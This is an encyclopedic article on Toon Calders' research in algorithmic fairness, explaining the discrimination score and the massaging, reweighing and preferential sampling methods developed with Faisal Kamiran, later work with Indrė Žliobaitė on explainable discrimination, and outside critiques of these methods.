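# Toon Calders' influence on algorithmic fairness: his students, his collaborators and the reweighing method

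## Toon Calders and the problem of classification without discrimination

Toon Calders is a Belgian computer scientist at the University of Antwerp who works on machine learning and data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets. In algorithmic fairness, the study of how to keep automated decisions from treating groups of people unfairly, he is known mainly for work he began in 2008 with Faisal Kamiran, then a doctoral student at Eindhoven University of Technology. They studied how a program can learn from records of past decisions without reproducing the discrimination in them.

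### Career

Calders earned a diploma in mathematics at Antwerp in 1999 and a doctorate in computer science there in May 2003. He stayed in the university's database research group until September 2006, then spent six years as an assistant professor at Eindhoven. According to his Brussels web page, he became an associate professor at the Université libre de Bruxelles in December 2012 and moved his main post back to Antwerp in February 2016. He returned as a full professor, according to the ICICIS conference's biography *Toon Calders*.

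Before 2009, Calders published mostly on pattern mining. The dblp bibliography lists, for example, a 2007 article with Bart Goethals on frequent itemsets, which are groups of items that often appear together, such as products in the same shopping basket. He began working on discrimination with Kamiran. Calders writes in a biography for a lecture website that he became Kamiran's day-to-day advisor in February 2008. Their first joint paper appeared a year later. Fairness has since been one of several research interests for Calders, and his University of Antwerp staff page also describes his work on changing networks and business process logs.

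DAI, a research group at Eindhoven, says on its project page *Fairness-aware AI* that Calders and Kamiran pioneered one approach to fairness in 2008, in which predictions are made under the constraint that the outcome be independent of a given attribute. The project's leader, Mykola Pechenizkiy, wrote several of the early papers with them, so this is a colleague's account.

### The problem and the discrimination score

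A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into "approve" and "refuse". Its developer starts with training data, a table in which each row describes a past case by its attributes (income, age, occupation) and has a label, the decision or outcome in that case. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that predicts the label from the attributes. One common kind builds a decision tree. It picks the attribute that best separates rows with different labels, splits the table on that attribute, and repeats this on each part until most rows in a part share a label. The tree sorts a new applicant into one of these parts by their attributes and predicts the most common label there. Developers usually measure a classifier's success by its accuracy, the share of cases for which the prediction matches the label.

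This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for past decisions from bad ones. If an employer used to turn down qualified women, a classifier that also turns them down will match the labels better than one that accepts them.

Kamiran and Calders (2009), in *Classifying without discriminating*, a paper for a conference in Karachi, took this as their starting point: given biased training data, learn a classifier whose predictions are impartial and still accurate. They tested a first solution on credit approval data and reported that it reduced discrimination significantly without losing too much accuracy. The fullest statement of the problem came from Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. There they assume one sensitive attribute with two values, which divides people into a favoured and a disadvantaged group, and a label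 that is either positive (the job, the loan) or negative. The discrimination score is

P(+ | favoured group) − P(+ | disadvantaged group)

that is, the share of the favoured group with the positive outcome minus the share of the disadvantaged group with it. The same formula applies to the labels in a dataset and to the predictions of a classifier. In a small example of ten job applicants, four of the five men got the job and two of the five women did, so the score is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40%. (These percentages are differences between two rates, so a score of 40% means a gap of 40 percentage points.) A score of zero for the predictions is the condition that the fairness literature calls demographic parity: both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate.

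Kamiran and Calders chose the difference between the two rates as their measure because it makes statistical sense and is easy to interpret. They noted that one could make a similar case for the ratio of the rates or for measures from information theory. A standard statistical test was less suitable because it shows whether a gap exists but not how severe it is.

### Where biased labels come from

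The 2012 paper describes three scenarios in which the problem can arise. In one, an employment bureau wants to automate part of its matching of candidates to jobs, using records that count a match as successful if the company hired the candidate. For higher board functions, companies had systematically favoured white men. The labels therefore reflect both a company's interest in a candidate's profile, which the bureau wants to predict, and a preference for white men.

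In another scenario, which involves no prejudice, several researchers each survey hospital patients in a different region, using vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious. If the researcher in Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, a classifier will learn to predict anxiety more often for people there. The "sensitive attribute" here is the source of the data, and requiring a score of zero means assuming that the gap between regions comes from the researchers, not the patients.

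The remaining scenario is the hardest for a bank to accept, because the labels are correct. Whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss affects the bank's risk, but the bank cannot easily observe it. If family support correlates with ethnicity, a model that uses ethnicity as a proxy will predict defaults better. Kamiran and Calders call such profiling economically sensible but "ethically and legally unacceptable".

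Their legal example of the same conflict is European car insurance. In historical data, male drivers have higher accident rates, so an insurer prices risk more accurately by charging women less. On 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that charging women less for insurance than men would be illegal from 21 December 2012. Kamiran and Calders cite the ruling as a case in which the law requires a non-discriminatory classifier even if it is less accurate. They accepted some gaps between men and women, however, writing that an insurer may count a driver's past accidents even if it then refuses more men than women. Demographic parity does not allow for such gaps, a problem that Calders later worked on with Indrė Žliobaitė.

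### The price in accuracy

The two goals conflict, and Kamiran and Calders calculated by how much. A perfect classifier for the ten applicants reproduces all ten labels. To reduce its score from 40% to zero while still hiring six people, it has to accept one more woman and one fewer man. Both groups then have a rate of 3/5, but two of the ten predictions no longer match the labels, so accuracy falls from 100% to 80%.

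In general, each such swap costs two predictions out of the total number of people, *d*. It lowers the score by 1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The smallest possible loss of accuracy is therefore

2 × (*d*₁/*d*) × (*d*₂/*d*) × (reduction in the score)

If the number of positive predictions may change, changing predictions only in the smaller group loses the least accuracy. The minimum loss then falls to the reduction in the discrimination score multiplied by that group's share of the population. The US census data that Kamiran and Calders used cover 48,842 people, of whom 16,192 are women, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The labels have a discrimination score of 19.45%. By these formulas, a perfect classifier would lose at least 6.4 percentage points of accuracy to reach a score of zero, or 8.6 points if the number of positive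 predictions had to stay the same.

Real classifiers can often do better than this linear trade-off suggests. Most of them produce a score for each person as well as a yes or no, so a developer can change the predictions for borderline cases, where the classifier was most likely to be wrong. Setting a different cut-off for each group loses the least accuracy, but Kamiran and Calders ruled that out for their own methods because it requires the sensitive attribute at the moment of decision, which may amount to reverse discrimination and may expose the decision-maker to legal liability. They wanted methods that use the attribute only during training.

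A loss of accuracy is a real loss in the mortgage scenario, where the labels are true, but not necessarily in the employment scenario. Discrimination produced the labels there, so a classifier that departs from them may be closer to the right answer. Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on high accuracy is debatable in that case. They kept the measure because any alternative would need an assumption about which labels are wrong, and would favour algorithms built on the same assumption. Their accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with the historical labels, whether or not those labels are right.

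### Why deleting the sensitive attribute is not enough

Three computer scientists at the University of Pisa had already shown why the obvious remedy, deleting the column for sex or ethnicity before training, does not work. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, the paper that gave the new line of research its name, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) proved a formal result on how apparently harmless rules can be discriminatory once someone combines them with background knowledge.

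*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of that work by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives an invented example from New York. A lender puts 25% of all people in the city in the bad-credit class, but 95% of those in one neighbourhood. Its records do not mention race, but census data show that 80% of the people in that neighbourhood are black. Out of every 100 people there, 95 are in the bad-credit class and only 20 are not black, so at least 75 of the 80 black residents must be in that class. This is 94%, about 3.7 times the rate for the city. Denying credit by neighbourhood in this way is known as redlining, so Kamiran and Calders speak of a redlining effect when discrimination remains after the sensitive attribute is deleted.

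They measured the effect by training decision trees on four datasets, once with the sensitive attribute and once without it. The table gives the discrimination score of the trees' predictions.

| Dataset | With the sensitive attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09% | 9.32% |
| US census income | 16.48% | 16.65% |
| Communities and crimes (US) | 40.14% | 38.07% |
| Dutch 2001 census | 34.91% | 17.92% |

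On the US census data, deleting the sex column made practically no difference; the score rose by 0.17 points, which is too small to mean anything. This is partly because other columns still reveal many people's sex. One records family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife", and the table also includes marital status, occupation and weekly working hours. In the Dutch data, where the task was to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation, deletion cut the score by about half but still left a gap of almost 18 points between men and women. How much deletion helps therefore depends on the other columns, so a developer cannot count on it.

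Kamiran and Calders also tried deleting the attributes that correlate most with the sensitive one, and used this as the baseline for their own methods. Each further deletion typically lowered the discrimination score, but it also reduced accuracy, because a column such as occupation carries legitimate information about income. There is a legal reason, too, not to stop at the sensitive attribute. Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which they quote, also forbids less favourable treatment based on a characteristic that generally belongs to people of one sex.

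### From detecting discrimination to learning without it

The Pisa group and the Eindhoven group worked on different tasks. Pedreschi and his colleagues wanted to help an auditor or regulator find discrimination in a set of past decisions. Their method extracts rules from the records, such as "black applicants in this city get the bad-credit class 75% of the time", and compares each with the same rule without race. If the second rule holds only 25% of the time, belonging to the group has tripled the risk, and the analyst decides what ratio counts as unlawful. The search covers many combinations of attributes because discrimination can be limited to a small subgroup. For example, women in general may get loans as easily as men while older women struggle to get car loans.

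Kamiran and Calders assumed that the data contained discrimination and asked how to build a classifier that would not continue it. They described their work as "a logical following step after the detection of discrimination". Their single score for the whole population is less detailed than the Pisa rules and can miss the niches of discrimination that the Pisa group was looking for, but it gives a learning algorithm one clear target. Before either group, the computer scientist C. Clifton had warned in a 2003 tutorial, cited by Ruggieri and colleagues, that classifiers could come to discriminate by race in home loans.

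The vocabulary soon changed. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, which presented another such method, replaced "discrimination" with "unfairness", partly because data miners often use "discrimination" to mean classification. The field stayed small for some years. In July 2015, *Fairness Constraints*, a paper on fair classification, still described the research on limiting discrimination in such systems as "a few pieces of work".

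By then the standard way to sort the remedies was by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes only the training data. Kamiran and Calders' first method, which relabels some of the training examples, is of this kind, as is their later method of reweighing. In-processing changes the learning algorithm so that it takes discrimination into account while building the model, as Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) did for decision trees in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*. Post-processing adjusts a finished model or its outputs. Ruggieri and colleagues set out all three strategies, and Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy worked on each, as they explain in their 2013 book chapter, *Techniques for discrimination-free predictive models*.

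Kamiran and Calders argued for pre-processing on practical grounds. A developer can use corrected training data with any learning algorithm, while a modified decision-tree algorithm is useful only where decision trees predict well.

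## Faisal Kamiran's doctoral research: relabelling, reweighing and sampling

Kamiran completed his doctorate at Eindhoven in October 2011, supervised by Calders and Paul De Bra, with a thesis titled *Discrimination-aware Classification*. He had come from Lahore, where he took a master's degree in computer science in 2006, and he returned there after his doctorate, first to Lahore Leads University and later to Information Technology University.

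Kamiran published most of the research in papers with Calders, on massaging in 2009, reweighing later that year and preferential sampling in 2010. In their 2012 journal article, Kamiran and Calders describe all three methods and test them on the same data. Each method reduces the discrimination score of the training data to zero, which is expected to make a classifier trained on that data discriminate less.

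The table applies the methods to the article's ten job applicants, whose labels have a score of 40%. The "estimated chance" of getting the job comes from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence.

| Applicant | Got the job | Estimated chance | Label after massaging | Weight in reweighing | Copies in preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
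| Man, native | yes | 98% | yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| Man, native | yes | 98% | yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| Man, native | yes | 89% | yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| Man, non-native | yes | 69% | **no** | 0.75 | **0** |
| Man, non-native | no | 30% | no | 2 | **2** |
| Woman, native | yes | 93% | yes | 1.5 | 1 |
| Woman, native | yes | 76% | yes | 1.5 | **2** |
| Woman, native | no | 40% | **yes** | 0.67 | **0** |
| Woman, non-native | no | 2% | no | 0.67 | 1 |
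| Woman, non-native | no | 2% | no | 0.67 | 1 |

### Massaging

Massaging changes labels in pairs. One rejected member of the disadvantaged group becomes accepted and one accepted member of the favoured group becomes rejected, so the total number of positive labels stays the same. The number of pairs needed is

M = (discrimination score) × (number of women) × (number of men) / (number of people)

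For the ten applicants, the formula gives 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1 pair. After that one swap, three of the five men and three of the five women have a positive label. For the whole census dataset, the formula gives about 2,100 pairs, or 8.6% of all labels. This matches the 8.6 points of accuracy that a perfect classifier would lose, because both figures are based on the fewest changes that close the gap.

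Massaging uses a ranker, a classifier that gives each person a probability of the positive label, to choose whose labels to change. It picks the rejected women with the highest probabilities and the accepted men with the lowest, since these are the borderline cases. In the example they are the woman at 40% and the man at 69%. The ranker has learned from the biased data, so its probabilities for women may be too low. But massaging compares women only with other women, so the bias changes their order only if it affects some of them more than others.

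Massaging puts false outcomes into the data, for example by recording that a woman who was rejected for a job got it. Kamiran and Calders themselves call the method "rather intrusive", and they respond mainly by limiting its use. They change as few labels as possible, and only in the training data, not in the test data. They compare this with a method by three researchers in Pisa, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, who continue relabelling until similar people in the two groups have consistent labels. Kamiran and Calders think the Pisa result is probably more desirable legally, but doubt that it is suitable for training a discrimination-free classifier.

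The objection is stronger if the labels are true, as in the mortgage scenario, than if discrimination produced them. Even in the second case, nothing in the data proves that this particular woman was treated unfairly.

### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every label as it is. Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy proposed it in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), a paper for a workshop in Miami that December. Each person gets a weight that depends only on their group and label:

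weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / (share of people with both)

The numerator is the expected frequency if group and label were independent, and the denominator is the observed frequency. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got the job, so the expected share of women who got the job is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all applicants. The observed share is only 20%, so each of these women gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.67 for rejected women, 0.75 for accepted men and 2 for the rejected man.

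With these weights, the two accepted women count as three people and the three rejected women as two. The four accepted men count as three and the one rejected man as two. Both groups therefore have a weighted acceptance rate of 3/5, and the total is still ten people with six positive labels.

A learning algorithm that counts examples can add up their weights instead. An error on an accepted woman then counts twice as much as one on an accepted man. Reweighing needs no ranker and has no settings to tune, but the algorithm must be able to handle weights.

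Balanced training data do not guarantee balanced predictions, as the ten applicants show. The full table in the article also lists each person's degree and the type of job they applied for, and no two applicants with the same ethnicity, degree and job type had different outcomes. A decision tree that keeps splitting until every part contains only one label will therefore reproduce all ten labels whatever the weights are, even without the sex column, and its score will still be 40%. After massaging, the same kind of tree reproduces the changed labels and has a score of zero. In larger datasets, similar people often have different labels, so the weights can change which label the tree predicts.

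### Sampling

For algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders change the number of training examples instead. They calculate how many people each combination of group and label should contain. In the example, each sex should have three accepted and two rejected people, so the method duplicates one accepted woman and one rejected man, and removes one rejected woman and one accepted man.

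Uniform sampling draws these people at random within each combination. Preferential sampling uses a ranker, as massaging does, and duplicates or removes the people closest to the borderline, assuming that discrimination is most likely to have decided their cases. It does not falsify any labels, but it removes two real cases from the data, the woman at 40% and the man at 69%, who are the same two people whose labels massaging changes. It duplicates the woman at 76% and the man at 30%.

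All three methods balance only the attribute that the developer has chosen, and they can widen the gap for another attribute. Five of the six native applicants got the job but only one of the four non-natives did, which gives a score of 58% for ethnicity. After massaging for sex, all six natives and none of the non-natives have a positive label, so the score for ethnicity rises to 100%. Preferential sampling has the same effect, and reweighing raises the score to about 70%. Ten people are too few to show how often this happens, but the 2013 chapter *Techniques for discrimination-free predictive models* warns that removing gender discrimination may introduce age discrimination. Combinations of attributes are harder to handle. Kamiran and Calders gave the example of data in which black women are at a disadvantage and white women are not, and left such cases to future work. The Alan Turing Institute's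 *Preferential Sampling*, a short guide to the method, still lists them among the method's limitations.

### Tests on the census data

Kamiran and Calders tested five versions of their methods: massaging with two different rankers, reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling. They tried each version with five classifiers and used 10-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had been the test set once. They changed only the nine training parts, so they measured the results on unaltered data.

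On the US census data, preferential sampling cut the score of a decision tree from 16.48% to 3.32%, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The starting figures are for a tree that also used the sex column. For trees without it, *Techniques for discrimination-free predictive models* reports that pre-processing cut the score from 16.65% to 3.32% and accuracy from 86.01% to 84.44%. A program that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, so these accuracies are less impressive than they look. The tree started about ten points above that baseline and lost between one and two of them. With a classifier that gives each person the most common label among the seven most similar people in the training data, preferential sampling cut the score from 17.93% to 0.11%.

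The theoretical minimum loss of accuracy for a perfect classifier is too high for a real one, because changing a wrong prediction makes it right. If a classifier is 86% accurate and someone changes 100 of its predictions at random within a group, about 86 become wrong and 14 become right, a net loss of 72. Kamiran and Calders therefore multiply the loss for a perfect classifier by (2 × accuracy − 1). By this formula, reducing the tree's score from 16.65% to 3.32% through random changes would lower accuracy by at least 3.2 points. Pre-processing lowered it by 1.6 points, probably because it mostly affected borderline predictions.

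Massaging and preferential sampling best balanced accuracy with low discrimination. Reweighing and uniform sampling did less well, though reweighing kept accuracy high. Almost all the combinations tested did better than the baseline of deleting the sex column and the columns most correlated with it. On the Dutch census and the US crime data, the methods also considerably reduced discrimination scores of up to about 40%, with little loss of accuracy.

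Pre-processing had more effect on unstable classifiers, whose predictions change a lot when a few training examples change. To check this, Kamiran and Calders massaged the data and then varied the number of similar people used for each prediction, from 1 to 19. As this number rose, the classifier became more stable, and both its accuracy and its remaining discrimination increased. Kamiran and Calders therefore suggest an unstable classifier if low discrimination is the priority and a stable one if accuracy is.

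Žliobaitė (2015) tested massaging again on the census data in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, using half of the data for training and half for testing. None of the classifiers in the paper's table used the sex column.

| Classifier | Score without massaging | Score with massaging | Accuracy without massaging | Accuracy with massaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
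| Logistic regression | 17.6% | 6.9% | 84.9% | 83.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 10.9% | 6.8% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| Decision tree | 17.9% | 6.1% | 85.0% | 83.5% |

Massaging helped in every case, but a gap of more than six points remained. Žliobaitė also found that the score is flawed because its maximum falls as a classifier accepts fewer people, reaching zero when it accepts nobody. In the data, 24.7% of people have a high income. If all of them were men, the score would be about 37%, so the actual score of 19.9% is 54% of the maximum. The decision tree predicted a high income for only 19.6% of people, and its score of 17.9% was 62% of the maximum at that rate. By this measure, the untreated tree's predictions were more discriminatory than the data, although their raw score was lower. Massaging reduced the 62% to 18%.

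Kamiran and Calders had assumed that a classifier would accept about the same share of people as were accepted in the data, but standard software does not ensure this. When Žliobaitė varied the cut-off for acceptance, massaging removed discrimination imprecisely and sometimes reversed it. Comparing methods by raw score, as the 2012 article does, is therefore reliable only if the classifiers accept similar shares of people.

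### Decision trees and naive Bayes

Kamiran also changed the classifier itself. In 2010 he and his colleagues changed how a decision tree algorithm chooses splits, so that it also measures how well a split separates the two groups and avoids splits that separate them. The usual measure of a split is the Gini index, which is zero if every part contains only one label and 0.5 if the labels are evenly mixed. Splitting the ten applicants by sex gives 0.40 and splitting them by ethnicity gives 0.32, so ethnicity predicts the outcome better. Splitting by ethnicity also leaves equal numbers of men and women in each part, so it is ideal under the new rule if sex is the only sensitive attribute.

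Their other change comes after training. Each leaf of a tree, one of the final groups into which it sorts people, has a predicted label. The researchers calculate how much the discrimination score and the accuracy would fall if they reversed that label, and start with the leaf that reduces discrimination most per point of accuracy lost. If reversing one leaf's label lowers the score by 10 points and accuracy by 10, and reversing another's lowers the score by 10 and accuracy by 30, they reverse the first. They repeat this until the score is low enough.

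The new splitting rule did little on its own to reduce discrimination. *Techniques for discrimination-free predictive models* calls this a "surprising failure" and does not establish the reasons. Relabelling the tree's leaves reduced the discrimination score on the census data to zero with reasonably high accuracy. Relabelling can continue until the tree meets the target on a validation set, which pre-processing cannot guarantee, but it works only for decision trees.

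Calders and the computer scientist Sicco Verwer developed three methods for naive Bayes classifiers, also in 2010. One adjusts the probability of a positive decision. Another trains a separate model for each group and then balances the two. The third adds a hidden variable for the label each person would have had without discrimination, and fits the model to the recorded labels on the assumption that discrimination distorted them. On the census data, Kamiran and Calders found that their pre-processing methods clearly did better than the best of these three and about as well as the modified decision trees.

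### Keeping the sensitive attribute out of the decision

Kamiran and Calders avoided using the sensitive attribute to make predictions partly because of the legal risk, and partly because they thought it contradictory to base a decision on someone's sex when the aim is for decisions not to depend on sex. They also repeated their tests with the sex column available at prediction time and got very similar results.

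Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue against using the attribute only during training. They use the same discrimination score, which they call the Calders-Verwer gap. They object that a classifier without access to sex can close the gap only through attributes that correlate with sex, so it favours people whose recorded attributes are typical of women.

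They illustrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, of which men had more, but the data also included hair length. A fair-classification method that used sex only during training nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted long-haired men with much less. They then took real data on about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme and changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The method newly rejected 43 students in the test data, five of whom were women.

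Lipton and colleagues recommend a separate cut-off for each group instead. They proved that, for the same acceptance rates, this is at least as accurate as any method that does not use the attribute at prediction time, and it keeps the order of candidates within each group. Kamiran and Calders had already accepted that group-specific cut-offs were a "top-line" for accuracy that their own methods could approach but not beat. The harm to individual women is a stronger objection, because their measures of accuracy and discrimination do not capture it. The experiments used the method from *Fairness Constraints*, so they do not show how often massaging or reweighing would cause this harm. But the argument applies to both, since they also produce classifiers that can use only the correlated attributes.

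Kamiran's later work moved towards separate cut-offs. He developed reject-option classification, a post-processing method, with Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang but without Calders. In *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2017) criticise the earlier methods because a developer has to process the data or modify the algorithm again for each new sensitive attribute. Work with the Dutch justice ministry's research centre and Statistics Netherlands had convinced them that this mattered in practice, where age, gender and race can all be relevant.

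Their method starts with an ordinary classifier and sets aside its uncertain predictions, those with a probability within some distance of 50%. In this zone, members of the disadvantaged group get the positive label and members of the favoured group the negative one. If a classifier had produced the ten applicants' estimated chances and the zone ran from 30% to 70%, the woman at 40% would be accepted and the man at 69% rejected. Massaging makes the same swap, but in the training data instead of the decisions. The classifier does not use the sensitive attribute, but the relabelling step does. In this example, it amounts to separate cut-offs of 30% for women and 70% for men, an approach Kamiran and Calders had ruled out in 2012.

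In one variant, the uncertain cases are those on which several classifiers disagree. Another adds situation testing, a procedure from discrimination lawsuits that compares a person with similar people. Kamiran and colleagues report better results on four datasets than earlier discrimination-aware classifiers achieved.

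## Which differences are unfair: the work with Indrė Žliobaitė and later students

The discrimination score that Kamiran and Calders used counts the whole difference between two groups, so a method that reduces it to zero also removes differences with a good explanation, such as drivers' past accidents in car insurance. Kamiran and Calders took up this problem with Indrė Žliobaitė, a computer scientist then at Bournemouth University in England. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) divided the score into the part that another attribute explains and the part it does not.

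### Splitting the difference

Their example is an invented university where most women apply for medicine and most men for computer science.

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 | 50 | 70 | 360 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

Overall, the university accepts 41% of the men and 19% of the women, a difference of 22 points. Part of the gap arises because more women apply for medicine, which is harder to get into. But each programme also accepts men at a rate 10 points higher than women.

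To separate the two effects, Žliobaitė and her colleagues estimate what each programme's acceptance rate would have been without bias. They use the mean of the men's and women's rates, which is 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. If everyone faced these rates, 36% of the men and 24% of the women would get in. The choice of programme therefore explains 12 of the 22 points, and the other 10 are unexplained. In general,

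explainable part = sum over programmes of (share of men applying − share of women applying) × (mean of the two acceptance rates)

Computer science contributes (0.8 − 0.2) × 40 = 24 points and medicine (0.2 − 0.8) × 20 = −12 points, which gives 12.

A method that forces the total difference to zero would overcorrect. Suppose it brought both groups to an overall rate of 30% by shifting each group's rates equally in the two programmes. Women would then have a 26% chance in medicine and a 46% chance in computer science, against 14% and 34% for men. Removing the 12-point difference explained by the choice of programme would therefore put men at a 12-point disadvantage within each programme.

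The total can also hide discrimination. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but 80% of the women applied for computer science and 80% of the men for medicine, the university would accept 31% of the women and 29% of the men. Women would seem to have a small advantage, although their chances would still be 10 percentage points lower in each programme. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In a well-known real case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to its graduate programmes in 1973. An analysis by department found a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

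The result depends on using the mean of the two rates. If each programme's actual acceptance rate were used instead, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, the programmes would explain 15.6 points and leave only 6.4 unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this alternative because bias against women has lowered the rate for medicine, where most applicants are women. Medicine would look more selective than it is, and the calculation would count part of the discrimination as explained.

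Their choice rests on a simple model of discrimination. A decision-maker first scores each applicant fairly, then adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a threshold. The share of men who gain from this roughly equals the share of women who lose, so the fair acceptance rate is about halfway between the observed rates for men and women. The model is better suited to a bank that lends to everyone who qualifies than to a university with a fixed number of places.

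### Removing only the unexplained part

The 2011 paper adapts two of Kamiran's methods, massaging and preferential sampling. The "local" versions divide the training data by the explanatory attribute, here the programme, and correct each part separately. Local massaging changes the labels of borderline applicants until men and women in the same programme both have the mean acceptance rate. In the university example, it would relabel 40 women as accepted and 10 men as rejected in medicine, and 10 women as accepted and 40 men as rejected in computer science. This changes 100 labels, compared with 220 for ordinary massaging.

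Local preferential sampling duplicates and removes borderline applicants instead. The paper's pseudocode, the outline a programmer would follow, sets the number of applicants duplicated and the number removed each at half the number of labels that local massaging changes. Followed literally, it would close only half the gap, raising the women's rate in medicine from 15% to 17.5% rather than 20%.

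Žliobaitė and colleagues tested both methods with decision trees on 15,696 people from the US census data and 60,420 records from the Dutch census. They treated each of the other attributes in turn as the explanation for the gap between men and women. On the US data, the local methods reduced the unexplained part to nearly zero in every case except local massaging with family relationship as the explanation. The original methods overcorrected and put men at a disadvantage when the explanation was marital status, age or weekly working hours. Accuracy fell by at most 5% with the local methods, measured against labels that still contained the discrimination.

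The local methods worked less well on the Dutch data, where few attributes correlate strongly with sex. Total and unexplained discrimination differed little in that data, so the methods were less needed.

Several attributes may matter together, such as working hours and experience, but as more are added, there are soon no people left who match on all of them. The researchers therefore used a clustering program to sort people into between 5 and 16 groups with similar attributes, and treated group membership as the explanatory attribute. The local methods again removed the unexplained part of the difference, while the original methods removed too much. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013), a journal article on the same approach, reports that the methods remove "almost exclusively" the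 undesirable part.

An outside test was less favourable. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016), which presents a competing causal method, checked many small subgroups for discrimination. After local massaging, it still found discrimination in 97 of 376 subgroups in the US data and 4 of 12 in the Dutch data. After local preferential sampling, the counts were 108 and 8. Correcting for one attribute after another does not solve this, because each correction can undo the balance achieved by an earlier one.

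The paper's opening example also appears to contain a mistake. To show that working hours may justify a gap in pay, it gives a table in which women in the US data work 36.4 hours a week and earn $10,900 a year on average, while men work 42.4 hours and earn $30,400. The pay figures are almost certainly the percentages of women and men who earn more than $50,000 (10.9% and 30.4%), since the difference between them, 19.5 points, matches the dataset's discrimination score. The formula does not depend on this table, but the example leaves unclear how much of the pay gap working hours explain.

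### How an unbiased procedure can discriminate

Žliobaitė and Calders also wrote for readers outside computer science. *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society* (Custers, Calders and colleagues, 2013) collects chapters by lawyers and computer scientists, and Calders' three co-editors all worked in law faculties. In their chapter, Calders and Žliobaitė argue that a learning algorithm can produce discriminatory decisions even if its only goal is accuracy and nobody involved is prejudiced, because such algorithms rely on the assumption that their training data are correct and represent the people they will be used on. The chapter describes three ways this assumption can fail.

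The labels may be wrong because they record biased decisions or because society has changed. American women earned 59 cents for every dollar men earned in 1979 and 81 cents in 2009, so a model trained on old data would underestimate women's incomes. According to the chapter, prejudice can make subjective labels wrong, such as a manager's opinion of a candidate, but not objective ones, such as whether a driver was drunk.

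Objective labels can still mislead if the sample is biased. In an invented example, the police test many young drivers for alcohol but stop drivers over 40 only if they seem drunk. A high share of the middle-aged women in the data will then have failed the test, and a classifier trained on that data may rate middle-aged women as especially dangerous.

Finally, the data may lack the attribute that matters, such as family support in the mortgage scenario. An insurer that uses age and sex as proxies for aggressive driving may charge a calm man more than an aggressive woman of the same age with the same car.

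Training a separate model for each group does not help if the past decisions were biased. In another of the chapter's examples, a model trained on women learns to admit those who score at least 80 on a test, while a model trained on men learns to admit those who score over 70. A man who scores 75 is admitted and a woman with the same score is rejected, although neither model contains any information about sex.

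The formula for explainable discrimination shows why deleting the sensitive attribute can make matters worse. A model of the university's decisions that has no data on sex can learn only the programmes' actual acceptance rates, 17% and 43%. It puts the difference between the programmes at 26 points, although the difference is 20 points for applicants of the same sex. The extra six points come from discrimination against women, but the model counts them as an effect of applying to medicine. Someone who knows the applicants' sex can separate the two effects. Žliobaitė and Bart Custers, the book's lead editor, argued in a 2016 article that using sensitive data may be necessary to avoid discrimination in such models. This conflicts with the common advice to protect people by not collecting such data.

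Žliobaitė continued to work on the subject independently of Calders. In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015), Žliobaitė classed the unexplained difference as a "conditional" measure, in contrast to "absolute" measures, which treat every gap as discrimination. That autumn Žliobaitė taught a course on non-discriminatory machine learning at Aalto University and the University of Helsinki. Žliobaitė's research page, *Ethics, transparency and accountability of AI*, describes it as the first full course on the topic in the world, to the best of the group's knowledge.

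### Who decides what counts as an explanation

The calculation can show how much of a gap an attribute accounts for, but not whether the attribute is a fair reason for it. In the US data, family relationship explains a large part of the income gap between men and women, but it is largely a proxy for sex. Žliobaitė and colleagues considered working hours a more reasonable explanation, and left the choice of which attributes to accept to the law or to domain experts.

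This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the hardest question outside the method. The 2011 paper assumes that all the unfairness in the data comes from treating people differently because of their sex, and it excludes cases where the explanatory attribute is itself a means of discrimination. Suppose the university wants fewer women, so it lowers the acceptance rate for medicine to 10% and raises the rate for computer science to 50%, for men and women alike. It would then accept 42% of the men and 18% of the women. Under the formula, all 24 points would count as explainable, because men and women have equal chances within each programme. In a chapter of the 2013 book, Kamiran and Žliobaitė describe this manoeuvre and count it as discrimination, but they can do so only because they know what the fair rates would have been, which real data do not show.

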